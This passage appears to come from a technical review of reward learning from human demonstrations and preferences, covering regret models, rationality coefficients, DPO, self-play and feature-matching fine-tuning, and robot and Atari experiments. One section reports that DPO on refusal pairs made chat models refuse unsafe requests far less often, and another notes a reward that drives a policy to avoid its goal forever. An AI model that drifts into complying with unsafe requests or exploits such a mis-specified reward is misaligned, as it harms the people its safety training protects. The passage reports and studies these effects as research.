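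The shift towards caution varied between tasks and was significant on two of the four. On another, several participants had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and the average preferred style was *less* cautious than their own. One of them complained, while watching their own driving, that the car left more room than they would have.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The significance test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as independent, which overstates the strength of the result. The simulator did not move, so participants may have misjudged speed, and they could choose only among four styles. But a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Only some of its participants preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapts to traffic.

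Both data sets may be correct here. A driver controls the car and a passenger does not, so a reward with a feature for who is driving could fit both. Adding the two likelihoods without that feature produces a compromise between a driver's taste and a passenger's, even though a self-driving car has only passengers.

### Judges who don't add up rewards

Some disagreements come from the modeller's formula and not from the people. Modellers usually sum a clip's rewards, but judges may go by its shortfall from the best available decisions, the alternative that Knox and colleagues propose and call *regret*. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s, and Q*(s,a) the highest expected total after taking action a first. Then

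regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s,a)), summing over the steps of the clip, and

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that judges will split evenly. But each step away wastes 2, one for the step itself and one for the step back, so the regrets are 0 and 4. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of judges will prefer the first clip.

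In the earlier example of a car near a brick wall, a sensible judge prefers the clip with the scrape to the one heading for a crash. If the reward has a feature for scrapes and the model scores each clip by summing its rewards, the preference gradient raises that feature's weight, because only the preferred clip contains a scrape. Demonstrations by drivers who avoid scrapes lower the weight. The two sources of data therefore seem to conflict, although the judge and the drivers all dislike scrapes.

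Knox and colleagues compared the regret and sum models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid and knew the reward or penalty for each event. The average loss per preference on held-out data, −log P, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model predicted best but still left most of the variation unexplained. It also led to a near-optimal policy more often when training sets were small, though both models always did so with several hundred preferences or more. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best decision, which is least plausible in tasks that people find hard. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) says that the regret model does not describe human preferences universally, but that the sum is rarely accurate for clips.

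The distinction between scoring by total reward and scoring by regret disappears when both routes start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. The two scores then differ only by a constant, which cancels in the comparison. Ordinary comparisons between two chatbot answers to the same question meet these conditions, so regret can't explain disagreement there.

One can change how people judge instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make judges follow a chosen model, either the sum or regret. Showing judges the relevant totals worked well, but it requires already knowing the reward. Training them in the chosen model also worked well, but when the researchers asked them to apply it in a new domain, they stopped conforming to one of the two models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question took little effort but helped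 only in some settings.

### When one source is noisier

Unequal noise cannot reverse a single pair, but it can produce a wrong ranking of several options when the modeller assumes the same β for both sources. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, and people demonstrate with β = 1 but compare B with C with β = 5. They demonstrate A, B and C in 46, 37 and 17 per cent of cases, and prefer B to C 98 per cent of the time. A joint fit with β = 1 for both sources and λ = 1 gives the options probabilities of 46, 48 and 7 per cent, which wrongly ranks B above A. This happens because the comparisons widen the gap between B and C, while A's reward stays on the scale of the demonstrations. With the correct β for each source, the fit recovers 1, 0.8 and 0 exactly.

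In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fit β separately for each type of feedback. They first give people a known reward, ask for feedback that serves it, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. In gridworld simulations, fitting β from four known rewards with five pieces of feedback each worked about as well as knowing the true β. Assuming β = 1 worked much worse when the simulated person was noisier than that.

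Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the person demonstrates C by mistake. The true reward gives this mistake a probability of 0.09 at β = 1 but only 0.002 at β = 3, so at β = 3 a single mistake is strong evidence against the true reward. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains a best fit at any β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the asymmetry, and with few demonstrations its method did best when it assumed the expert was less rational than they really were.

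This advice does not carry over directly to a joint fit. Ghosal and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector, so the reward cannot be rescaled to compensate for an error in β. When the scale of the reward is free, only the ratio between the two coefficients matters. Neither underestimating nor overestimating a coefficient is then the safer error, because underestimating one amounts to overestimating the other.

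They also ran a study in which seven people steered a marker across coloured squares and compared finished routes. Steering was deliberately hard, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to optimal. The benefit was clearest when the program chose which type of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). These tests pool 35 trials from the seven people, so the exact p-values are not very reliable, but the pattern is what one would expect when steering is hard.

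Estimating the ratio of the coefficients from the conflicting data, without calibration, fails in the 60/10/30 example because no positive coefficients reproduce both splits. The likelihood is highest when the fit disregards one side's preference. For λ below about 0.64, the best fit sets the judges' β to zero, which treats their choices as coin tosses. Above 0.64, it makes the reward gap between B and C vanishingly small and the judges' β enormous, which treats the demonstrators as indifferent between B and C. The fit improves in both cases, but λ still determines whose preference the reward follows.

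### Choosing λ on held-out judgements

Engineers often choose a weight like λ by holding out some data, fitting the reward at several values of λ and keeping the value that best predicts the held-out data. This works when the preferences and demonstrations agree, because the demonstrations reduce the effect of noise in a small set of preferences. When they disagree and data are plentiful, the chosen λ depends on which type of data is held out. In the example, the largest λ tested best predicts held-out comparisons, while λ = 0 best predicts held-out demonstrations.

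The held-out judgements therefore have to match the purpose of the reward as closely as possible. For a self-driving car, passengers would rate whole journeys in cars trained with different values of λ. Collecting these ratings takes a lot of work, because each λ needs its own reward and trained policy, and measuring a preference between two policies to within seven percentage points takes about 200 judgements.

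Some methods have no λ to choose. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) criticise hand-set weights and learn a distribution over rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, each with its own likelihood. Their argument is good when all the feedback reflects one reward, as their model assumes. When the groups supplying demonstrations and comparisons really disagree, the amount of data from each sets the weighting by default, because the exact product of likelihoods corresponds to λ = n_P/n_D. With 1,000 demonstrations, C ranks above B if there are fewer than 500 comparisons and below it if there are more.

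### Keeping both possibilities open

Bayesian inference does not resolve the conflict if its model is wrong. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, the posterior's 95 per cent credible interval for the probability that B beats C is 55 to 60 per cent. Neither the demonstrations nor the comparisons support any value in that range, and more data only narrow the interval. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that such a conflict should instead increase uncertainty.

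Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from two finished rewards, such as one fitted to each data set. It then builds a distribution in four steps:

1. Draw a random mixing proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from a policy trained on the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from a policy trained on the second.
3. Fit a single reward to this mixed set by maximum causal entropy, as if one person had demonstrated all of it.
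4. Keep that reward as one sample, and repeat with a new b.

Because maximum causal entropy matches features, each sampled reward leads to behaviour whose average features lie between those of the two original policies. Under the true reward, that behaviour therefore scores at least as well as the worse of the two policies. The joint fit has no such guarantee, because its probabilities can lie outside the range of the two separate fits.

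To apply this to the 60/10/30 example, we need a value for A in the preference-based reward, since the judges never saw A. If A keeps its 60 per cent, the two policies choose B in 10 and 28 per cent of cases, and the sampled rewards cover the range between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw b from a distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1. With large simulated sets, about 54 per cent of the sampled rewards then rank C above B, and 46 per cent rank B above C. This distribution preserves the uncertainty about whether B or C is better, whereas the joint fit at λ = 1 gives B a lead of 0.29.

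Knowing this is useful if the robot can wait or ask. In a simulated kitchen, one reward favours cake and the other toast, and both foods start with dough, so the sensible plan is to make the dough and wait for more information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the size of the cake reward and found that MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to let one reward overwhelm the other, although the robot sometimes did nothing.

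The variant takes each feature's weight from either input, which protects against each source being wrong about a different feature. In the kitchen example, it also makes the robot keep some flour for pasta, although neither reward would lead the robot to make pasta. Keeping that flour has no benefit if the two sources are right to rule pasta out. Neither version protects against an error that both sources share in every feature.

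The main drawback is computation. Each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge could be prohibitive in realistic environments. Brown and colleagues object that the method is also limited to linear rewards and to environments small enough to list every state.

### The case for trusting the preferences

People can recognise good behaviour that they can't produce. Basu's participants could have driven more cautiously but didn't, yet they preferred caution when they saw it from the passenger seat. Comparing two finished routes also requires no steering or planning. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a bias in how people predict the effects of their actions distorts their demonstrations but doesn't affect a choice between completed routes. In their simulations, fitting β did not correct for the bias in demonstrations by over-optimistic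 planners.

The modeller also knows the judge's choice set but has to assume the demonstrator's, a limitation that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. If the demonstrators in the example never thought of B, their 10 per cent is weak evidence of how good B is.

Finally, judging behaviour is closer to the purpose of the reward than demonstrating it is. Engineers will use the reward to score a machine's behaviour, and the people affected will live with the results, not the work of producing them. If B is tedious for a person but effortless for a machine, the demonstrators' reluctance to do B is irrelevant.

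### The case for trusting the demonstrations

Demonstrators bear the consequences of what they do. Someone who drives to work every day has weighed time against comfort and risk in a way that a person rating ten-second clips has not. Raters don't have to live with their choices, so they can favor an ideal they would never act on. In the driving study, participants preferred whichever style they believed was their own, and they were often wrong about which one that was, so their ratings may partly reflect how they like to see themselves.

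The preferences people report also depend on how the question is asked, so a modeller who relies on them is also relying on the interface used to collect them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shifted people's answers by training them and, in some settings, just by rewording the question, while the underlying reward stayed the same.

Demonstrations also show complete behaviour. When the modeller sums rewards over each clip, comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal whether each step earns +1 or −1, yet with +1 the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. Knox and colleagues found that the summed model performed catastrophically in such tasks without a special fix. A few demonstrations that reach the goal would rule out the +1 reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a more general result: combining two data sources with different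 ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. In the 60/10/30 example, dropping the demonstrations would leave no evidence about A, the option people choose most.

That suggests trusting each source for a different part of the ranking. The demonstrations should set A's place, which nobody disputes. The judges' order of B and C is more trustworthy if they saw complete outcomes and B is known to be hard or tiring to produce. Without such evidence, a wide distribution represents the uncertainty better than any single λ. The easiest way to get the evidence is to show the demonstrators B and C side by side and ask them to choose. If they choose C again, the two groups want different things, and no reward will satisfy both. If they choose B, they can explain why they didn't demonstrate it.

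## What does the combination become when a language model is its own reward model?

So far, the reward function and the policy have been separate models, one to score answers and one to write them. But a language model gives every answer a probability, which we can convert into a reward. We can then train the language model directly on both the preference and maximum-entropy likelihoods, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

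### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which appeared earlier as a rival to PARED, does this for the preference term. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the last stage of the usual pipeline, which maximises the reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model p₀. The solution, derived earlier, is the policy π(i) = p₀(i) exp(r(i)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(k) exp(r(k)/τ). (Papers on DPO write β for τ, so their β is the inverse of the rationality coefficient.) The pipeline uses this equation to get from a reward to a policy. DPO uses it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

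r(i) = τ log(π(i)/p₀(i)) + τ log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Bradley–Terry then becomes

P(w beats l) = σ(τ log(π(w)/p₀(w)) − τ log(π(l)/p₀(l))),

which contains no reward function, only the policy and the reference model. The table checks this on the toy example with τ = 0.5.

| Answer | Reference p₀ | Reward r | Best policy π | τ log(π/p₀) |
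|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.16 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 | −1.31 |

The last column is the *implicit reward*. Each entry is 1.31 below the true reward, so the differences between answers exactly match the true differences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some log-ratio of this form up to a constant for each question.

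Write r̂(i) for the implicit reward. The gradient of the DPO log-likelihood for one pair is

τ σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)).

This is the Bradley–Terry gradient for a neural network, with τ∇log π in place of ∇r. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without the factor σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)).

### Fine-tuning as a MaxEnt likelihood

Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(d) for each demonstrated answer d. This is exactly the MaxEnt loss after the same substitution, although it contains no explicit reward or negatives. With a reference model, the MaxEnt likelihood of a demonstration is p(d) = p₀(d) exp(r(d)/τ) / Z, where Z sums the numerator over all possible answers. The reference model p₀ acts as a *base measure*, the weight each answer has before the reward changes it. Replacing r with the implicit reward turns each p₀(k) exp(r(k)/τ) into π(k). The numerator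 becomes π(d) and the denominator becomes the sum of π over all answers, which is one, so p(d) = π(d).

The partition function is now always one, so it no longer has to be estimated from samples. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) with a softmax over its vocabulary. These probabilities therefore add up to one at every step, and so do the probabilities of all complete answers.

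The negatives also seem to vanish from the gradient. The general MaxEnt gradient subtracts the expected gradient of the reward, which here is proportional to Σ π(j) ∇log π(j). This equals Σ ∇π(j), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The other answers still lose probability when the demonstrated one gains it, because the softmax normalizes the probabilities at each step.

### The joint objective and its gradient

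Adding the two terms gives

L = average of log π(d) + λ × average of log σ(r̂(w) − r̂(l)),

which is fine-tuning plus λ times DPO. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both obtain it as a special case of their joint objective. Its gradient is

average of ∇log π(d) + λτ × average of σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)).

At the start of training π equals p₀, so every implicit reward is zero and the factor σ is one half. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, a common choice, each demonstration has a coefficient of 1 and each pair has a coefficient of 0.05. Setting λ = 1 to treat the two sources equally therefore gives each demonstration twenty times the weight of a pair in the first step.

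This happens because τ also sets how closely the demonstrators are assumed to follow the reward. The demonstration likelihood divides the reward by τ and the preference likelihood does not, so the rationality coefficient β is 1/τ for demonstrators and 1 for judges. At τ = 0.1, the objective assumes that demonstrators follow the reward ten times as closely as judges do. This is strange, given that people in the steering experiment were noisier when they demonstrated. Engineers choose τ to control how far the policy moves, and probably few of them intend it as an assumption about the demonstrators.

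The base measure, which enters only the demonstration term, causes a further mismatch. In the earlier example, both sources favour option 1 by 80 to 20. If the reference model already matches the demonstrations and τ = 1, the fine-tuning term has its optimum at 80 to 20, while the DPO term has its optimum at the pipeline's 94 to 6. With λ = 1, the combined optimum is about 90 to 10. The terms therefore conflict even though people are perfectly consistent. At τ = 1, the conflict would disappear if the reference model were uniform.

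### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so both answers can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers and a single label that ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the first. A policy that gives half its probability to the first answer and half to the third, which is the worst, therefore fits the label perfectly. Adding log π for the first answer to the objective makes the best policy always give that answer.

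This shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. If each answer's score could be adjusted independently, a small DPO step would always make the winner more likely. The winner can become less likely because answers share parameters, and this sharing also determined whether gradients conflicted in the earlier examples.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which multiplies a score for how strongly each word denies something. The scores are −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". At the start of training, θ = 0 and the model says "No" 60 per cent of the time, "Never" 30 per cent and "Yes" 10 per cent. A judge prefers "No" to "Never". Training can make "No" more likely relative to "Never" only by lowering θ, which also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. The table shows where training ends if "No" is also the demonstration and τ = 0.1.

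| Objective | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60% | 26% | 13% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Joint, λ = 5 | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Joint, λ = 20 | 41% | 8% | 51% |
| DPO only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fine-tuning term prevents the collapse at every finite λ, but at λ = 20 the model still says "Yes" more often than "No".

Real models behave similarly. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability while the preference loss also falls. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes"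 was among the tokens that gained most. Their analysis gives the same explanation as the toy model. Each token has an output vector, and a DPO step favours tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the winner's vector and the loser's. When those two vectors are similar, their shared part cancels, and what remains may have little to do with the winner's meaning.

Using DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and another model judged which were refusals. In over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT.

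In this experiment, adding a fine-tuning term prevented the fall, but removing the badly chosen pairs that caused it worked better. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its two answers are. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate more than adding the fine-tuning term did.

A drop in the winning answer's probability isn't always a fault. In the first table, B beats C, yet the best policy lowers B's probability from 30 to 16 per cent because A is better than both. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to answers at least as good as the winner. They suspect it is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

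### Recipes that add the likelihood term

Liu and colleagues reach the combined objective from a different direction. They ask for the policy that does best under a pessimistic reward, one that fits the preferences but gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. For a fixed reward, the most that any policy can earn after the KL penalty is τ log Z. Subtracting the baseline's average reward leaves

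τ log Z − average baseline reward = −τ × average of log(π(d)/p₀(d)), over baseline answers d.

The pessimistic penalty is therefore τ times the fine-tuning loss, plus a constant. It is also τ times the dual function from the derivation of MaxEnt, now with a base measure. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy whose answers the preference data cover well. They note that changing DPO's own KL weight only rescales each pair's gradient, whereas the fine-tuning term changes the direction of the update. Their method beat DPO on the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks for two series of Zephyr chat models.

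*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the combination to reasoning. Over several rounds of training, it raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent. That gain includes the effect of repeated rounds, so it doesn't measure the effect of the likelihood term alone. Under plain DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions fell, especially when the model had already been fine-tuned on them, so fine-tuning first did not replace the term. Fine-tuning alone made the rejected solutions almost as likely as the chosen ones, because nothing in its objective separates them. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes the same addition to DPO, with a weight of 0.2 on the likelihood term (λ = 5 in the notation used here).

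These recipes date from 2024, and several from 2026 return to separate stages. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) fine-tunes on the chosen answers and then runs plain DPO on the same pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also fine-tunes first, following the recipe that the research institute Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B. The recipe's DPO stage divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length and sets τ = 5. For a 50-token answer, this is equivalent to τ = 0.1 without the division, so τ values in different papers are not directly comparable.

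Preference training has also become a smaller part of the training process. Lambert describes current practice as fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A handful of recipes can't show how common the joint loss still is, but the joint loss is clearly not a standard part of DPO.

### When the added term hurts

The fine-tuning term is a MaxEnt likelihood only if someone chose the answer from everything the model could have written. The winner of a preference pair was chosen over just one alternative, so treating it as a demonstration assumes a vastly larger choice set than the judge had. Doing so also uses the same judgement twice, once in each term.

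In the toy example, suppose the reference model in the first table writes both answers in each pair, and judges follow Bradley–Terry with the true rewards. C is the worst answer, but the reference model writes it half the time, often for both answers in a pair, so it makes up 35 per cent of the winners. B makes up 34 per cent and A only 30. Fine-tuning on the winners pulls the model towards these shares, which are better than the reference model's but far from those of the best policy, which writes A 80 per cent of the time. A larger weight on the fine-tuning term makes the model imitate the winners more strongly, even when they are only the better of two poor answers.

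So the term helps when the winners are themselves good, such as correct solutions to a mathematics problem or refusals of dangerous requests. When both answers are weak, it makes more sense to take demonstrations from a separate source or to fine-tune only on winners that pass an absolute quality test.

### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, needs no human comparisons. It uses DPO's loss on pairs in which the winner is a demonstration and the loser is the model's own answer. Zeng and colleagues set out each round as follows:

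1. For every question in the demonstration data, draw an answer from the current model π_t.
2. Train a new model on the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the winner, the drawn answer as the loser and π_t as the reference.
3. Use the new model as π_t in the next round.

By the density-ratio result, a full round fits an implicit reward of log μ − log π_t plus a constant, where μ is the distribution of demonstrations. The new model is therefore

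π_{t+1} ∝ π_t (μ/π_t)^(1/τ).

Training leaves the model unchanged once π_t equals μ, the distribution of the demonstrations. Whether it reaches that point depends on τ, because each full round multiplies the error in the model's log-odds by 1 − 1/τ. At τ = 2 the error halves each round, and at τ = 1 a single round removes it. At τ = 0.1 the factor is −9, so the model overshoots and the error grows ninefold each round. Engineers avoid this by stopping each round long before it converges, so the number of training steps matters as much as τ.

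Zeng and colleagues ran two rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Its score on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after the first round and fell to 3.29 after the second. A version that trained a separate reward model on the same kind of pairs and then used reinforcement learning scored 6.33 and 6.60. Either overshooting or a badly chosen learning rate could explain the drop, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

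*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained on similar pairs, with teachers' writing as the winners and model outputs as the losers. For feedback on essays, its first DPO settings (τ = 0.2, two passes through the data) led to unstable training and malformed text. When demonstrations are the winners, the two answers usually differ in many ways at once, and the loss rewards the model for exaggerating all of them.

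SPIN can also serve as the demonstration term in a joint objective, and Li and colleagues define one that adds it to ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs. Both terms are then pairwise, so neither directly prevents the probability of good answers from falling.

### Matching features on the model's own outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning should match every average in the demonstrations when its objective is maximized, but in practice it doesn't always. In the study of teaching, 27 per cent of the human comments on essays contained a question, compared with 41.5 per cent of the fine-tuned model's comments. One likely reason is that fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token from the human-written text before it, whereas in use the model continues its own text, and small early errors can lead to text unlike any it was trained on.

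*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) introduces energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which corrects feature averages on the model's own outputs. For each context, EBFT samples several continuations and feeds them to a frozen copy of the original model, whose internal activations serve as the feature vector φ. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the sampled continuations and the features of the real continuation.

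To lower this loss by reinforcement learning, EBFT gives each drawn continuation y the reward

2φ(y)·φ(d) − 2φ(y)·(average φ of the other continuations),

where d is the real continuation. The first part rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to what the model already writes. On average this is a linear reward with weights 2 × (demonstrated features − expected features), which is twice the MaxEnt gradient.

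Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. They compared EBFT with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing its tests. The table gives each method's best results.

| Method | Correct at first attempt | Correct in at least one of 16 | Loss on held-out text | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
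| Fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT matched the test-based reward on accuracy without running any tests. More surprisingly, it predicted held-out solutions better than fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning trains for exactly that. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to a rescaling of the features that makes their loss approximate the likelihood when the model is already close to the data. This advantage almost disappeared on raw code without instructions (0.499 against 0.501), though accuracy at the first attempt still rose from 50.4 to 54.8 per cent. On translation, EBFT's quality score was slightly higher than fine-tuning's (0.725 against 0.717).

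They also added the fine-tuning loss to EBFT, with weights of 0, 0.03 and 0.1. A larger weight lowered the held-out loss faster, from about 0.25 to 0.21 at the end of training, and barely changed accuracy or the feature mismatch. The two terms are compatible because both target the demonstrators' distribution, which isn't true of fine-tuning and DPO.

EBFT is slower than fine-tuning because it generates text at every step. The experiments only go up to 7 billion parameters and train on continuations of a few tokens. EBFT also doesn't produce a reusable reward function, because its weights differ for every context and shrink as the model improves. An engineer who wants to score another model's answers, or combine the demonstrations with later preferences, would still have to fit a reward.

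## Does combining the two work better in experiments?

Since 2018, researchers have mostly reported that a robot, game player or language model learns better from demonstrations and preferences together than from one of them alone. Few of their experiments maximise the joint likelihood L(θ) exactly. They have also used demonstrations to train the policy before any preferences arrive, to set a prior over rewards, and to decide which moments of a clip to weight most. In most of the experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward.

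### Demonstrations first, preferences second

An early large test used Atari video games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score:

1. An expert plays a few episodes, and the policy learns to imitate them.
2. The policy plays the game, and an annotator compares random pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
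3. A neural network reward fits the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
4. The policy trains on this reward by reinforcement learning. The expert's moves stay in its training data, and an extra loss term favours them over other moves.
5. The annotator compares clips of the new behaviour, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

In this version, the demonstrations influence the reward only by changing which clips the annotator sees, and they never enter the reward's likelihood. A second version also paired early clips with clips of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clip as preferred. These are the uncorrected pairs whose target is a density ratio.

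The longest schedule had 6,800 labels and the shortest about 1,100. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with three runs per condition.

| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to preferences |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Large gain; no progress without them |
| Hero | Large gain; without them, extra labels did not help |
| Q*bert | Large gain; 1,100 labels with them beat 6,800 without |
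| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | Harmful |

Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero are hard to explore. An agent that has barely left the starting area produces clips that all look alike, so φ_w − φ_l is close to zero for the features that matter and the annotator can teach it very little. Demonstrations help the agent reach parts of the game where comparing clips is more informative. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them. In Enduro, where demonstrations hurt performance, the expert played relatively poorly, and Ibarz and colleagues think this was the reason.

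Preferences also improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games even the fewest labels were enough. In Private Eye, preferences seriously hurt performance unless the automatic labels were included, which is some evidence for using demonstrations to train the reward as well as the policy.

A physical robot can't practise for 50 million steps, and a person will answer only so many questions, so Palan and colleagues tried to learn more from each one. DemPref, the Bayesian method described earlier, starts from a uniform distribution over all weight vectors θ of length at most 1 and updates it on the demonstrations. The person then compares pairs of trajectories, chosen so that either answer would remove as much probability as possible.

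With the exact Bradley–Terry formula, this way of choosing pairs gives the highest possible score to two identical trajectories, because the amounts removed by the two answers always add up to one and identical trajectories remove one half either way. Palan and colleagues replace σ(x) with the approximation min(1, e^x), under which identical trajectories score zero. The search can still settle on an uninformative pair, so in the full method the person ranks the two new trajectories together with their own demonstration. The trajectory they choose replaces the demonstration in the next question.

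In simulation, DemPref needed fewer questions than a method that used preferences alone. Fifteen people then each spent about 30 minutes training a real robot arm with seven joints to reach for a target. They rated DemPref better than inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations at learning what they wanted, and they preferred using it. These ratings support adding preferences to demonstrations, but only the simulations tested whether demonstrations improve on preferences alone.

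*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) develops the same approach. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) extends the questions from pairs to larger sets of options and proves that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is the most efficient order. The demonstrations would be the same whatever the robot had already learned, but the robot can use what it has learned to choose its questions, so having the demonstrations first can only improve that choice.

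### One discriminator for both kinds of data

Later systems kept the demonstrations in the reward's loss throughout training. Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, start from a discriminator that separates the expert's actions from the policy's. Its output approaches a density ratio, which goes flat as the policy improves, but a preference between two clips stays the same. Their method, AILP, resolves this clash by adding the policy's log-probability back before it scores a clip. If φ(s,a) estimates log π(a|s) − log q(a|s), where π is the policy and q the expert, then

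r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − φ(s,a) ≈ log q(a|s),

which no longer depends on the policy. This is the correction for the sampling distribution that noise-contrastive estimation also uses. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the policy to visit varied states, so that the first comparisons show different behaviour.
2. Let the policy act, and every 5,000 steps collect a batch of new preferences (normally 20) on pairs whose outcome the current reward finds hard to predict.
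3. Update the discriminator on its classification loss plus α times a preference loss.
4. Train the policy on the new reward, and return to step 2.

The preference loss is a *hinge loss*, which is zero when the winner's total reward is at least as high as the loser's and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The Bradley–Terry loss was less stable in the tests, perhaps because it keeps pushing the rewards of two clips apart even when the clips are almost equally good. Leaving out the log π correction also hurt performance, which is direct evidence that the conflict between the two targets matters.

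The main tests used six simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, with ten random seeds and labels from the true reward. With one demonstration, AILP learned faster than both the preference-only method PEBBLE and two versions of PEBBLE that also used demonstrations. With demonstrations alone, success levelled off early at a low rate. On a simulated runner, PEBBLE learned faster at first, and AILP caught up only by the end.

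Taranovic and colleagues also varied the amount of each kind of data on one task, which was to open a window. The imperfect demonstrations came from partly trained policies that could not reliably finish their tasks.

| New preferences per 5,000 steps | No demonstrations | One expert | One imperfect | Nine expert | Nine imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55% | 7% | 87% | 28% |
| 1 | 8% | 77% | 75% | 88% | 92% |
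| 5 | 65% | 85% | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| 20 | 98% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 95% |

The second row gives the strongest evidence for combining the two. One imperfect demonstration alone gives 7 per cent success and one preference per batch alone gives 8, but together they give 75. In the last row, preferences alone are sufficient and demonstrations add nothing. The figures are noisy (three expert demonstrations with 20 preferences per batch gave only 82 per cent), but noise of that size can't explain a jump from 8 to 75.

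### Joint training of language models

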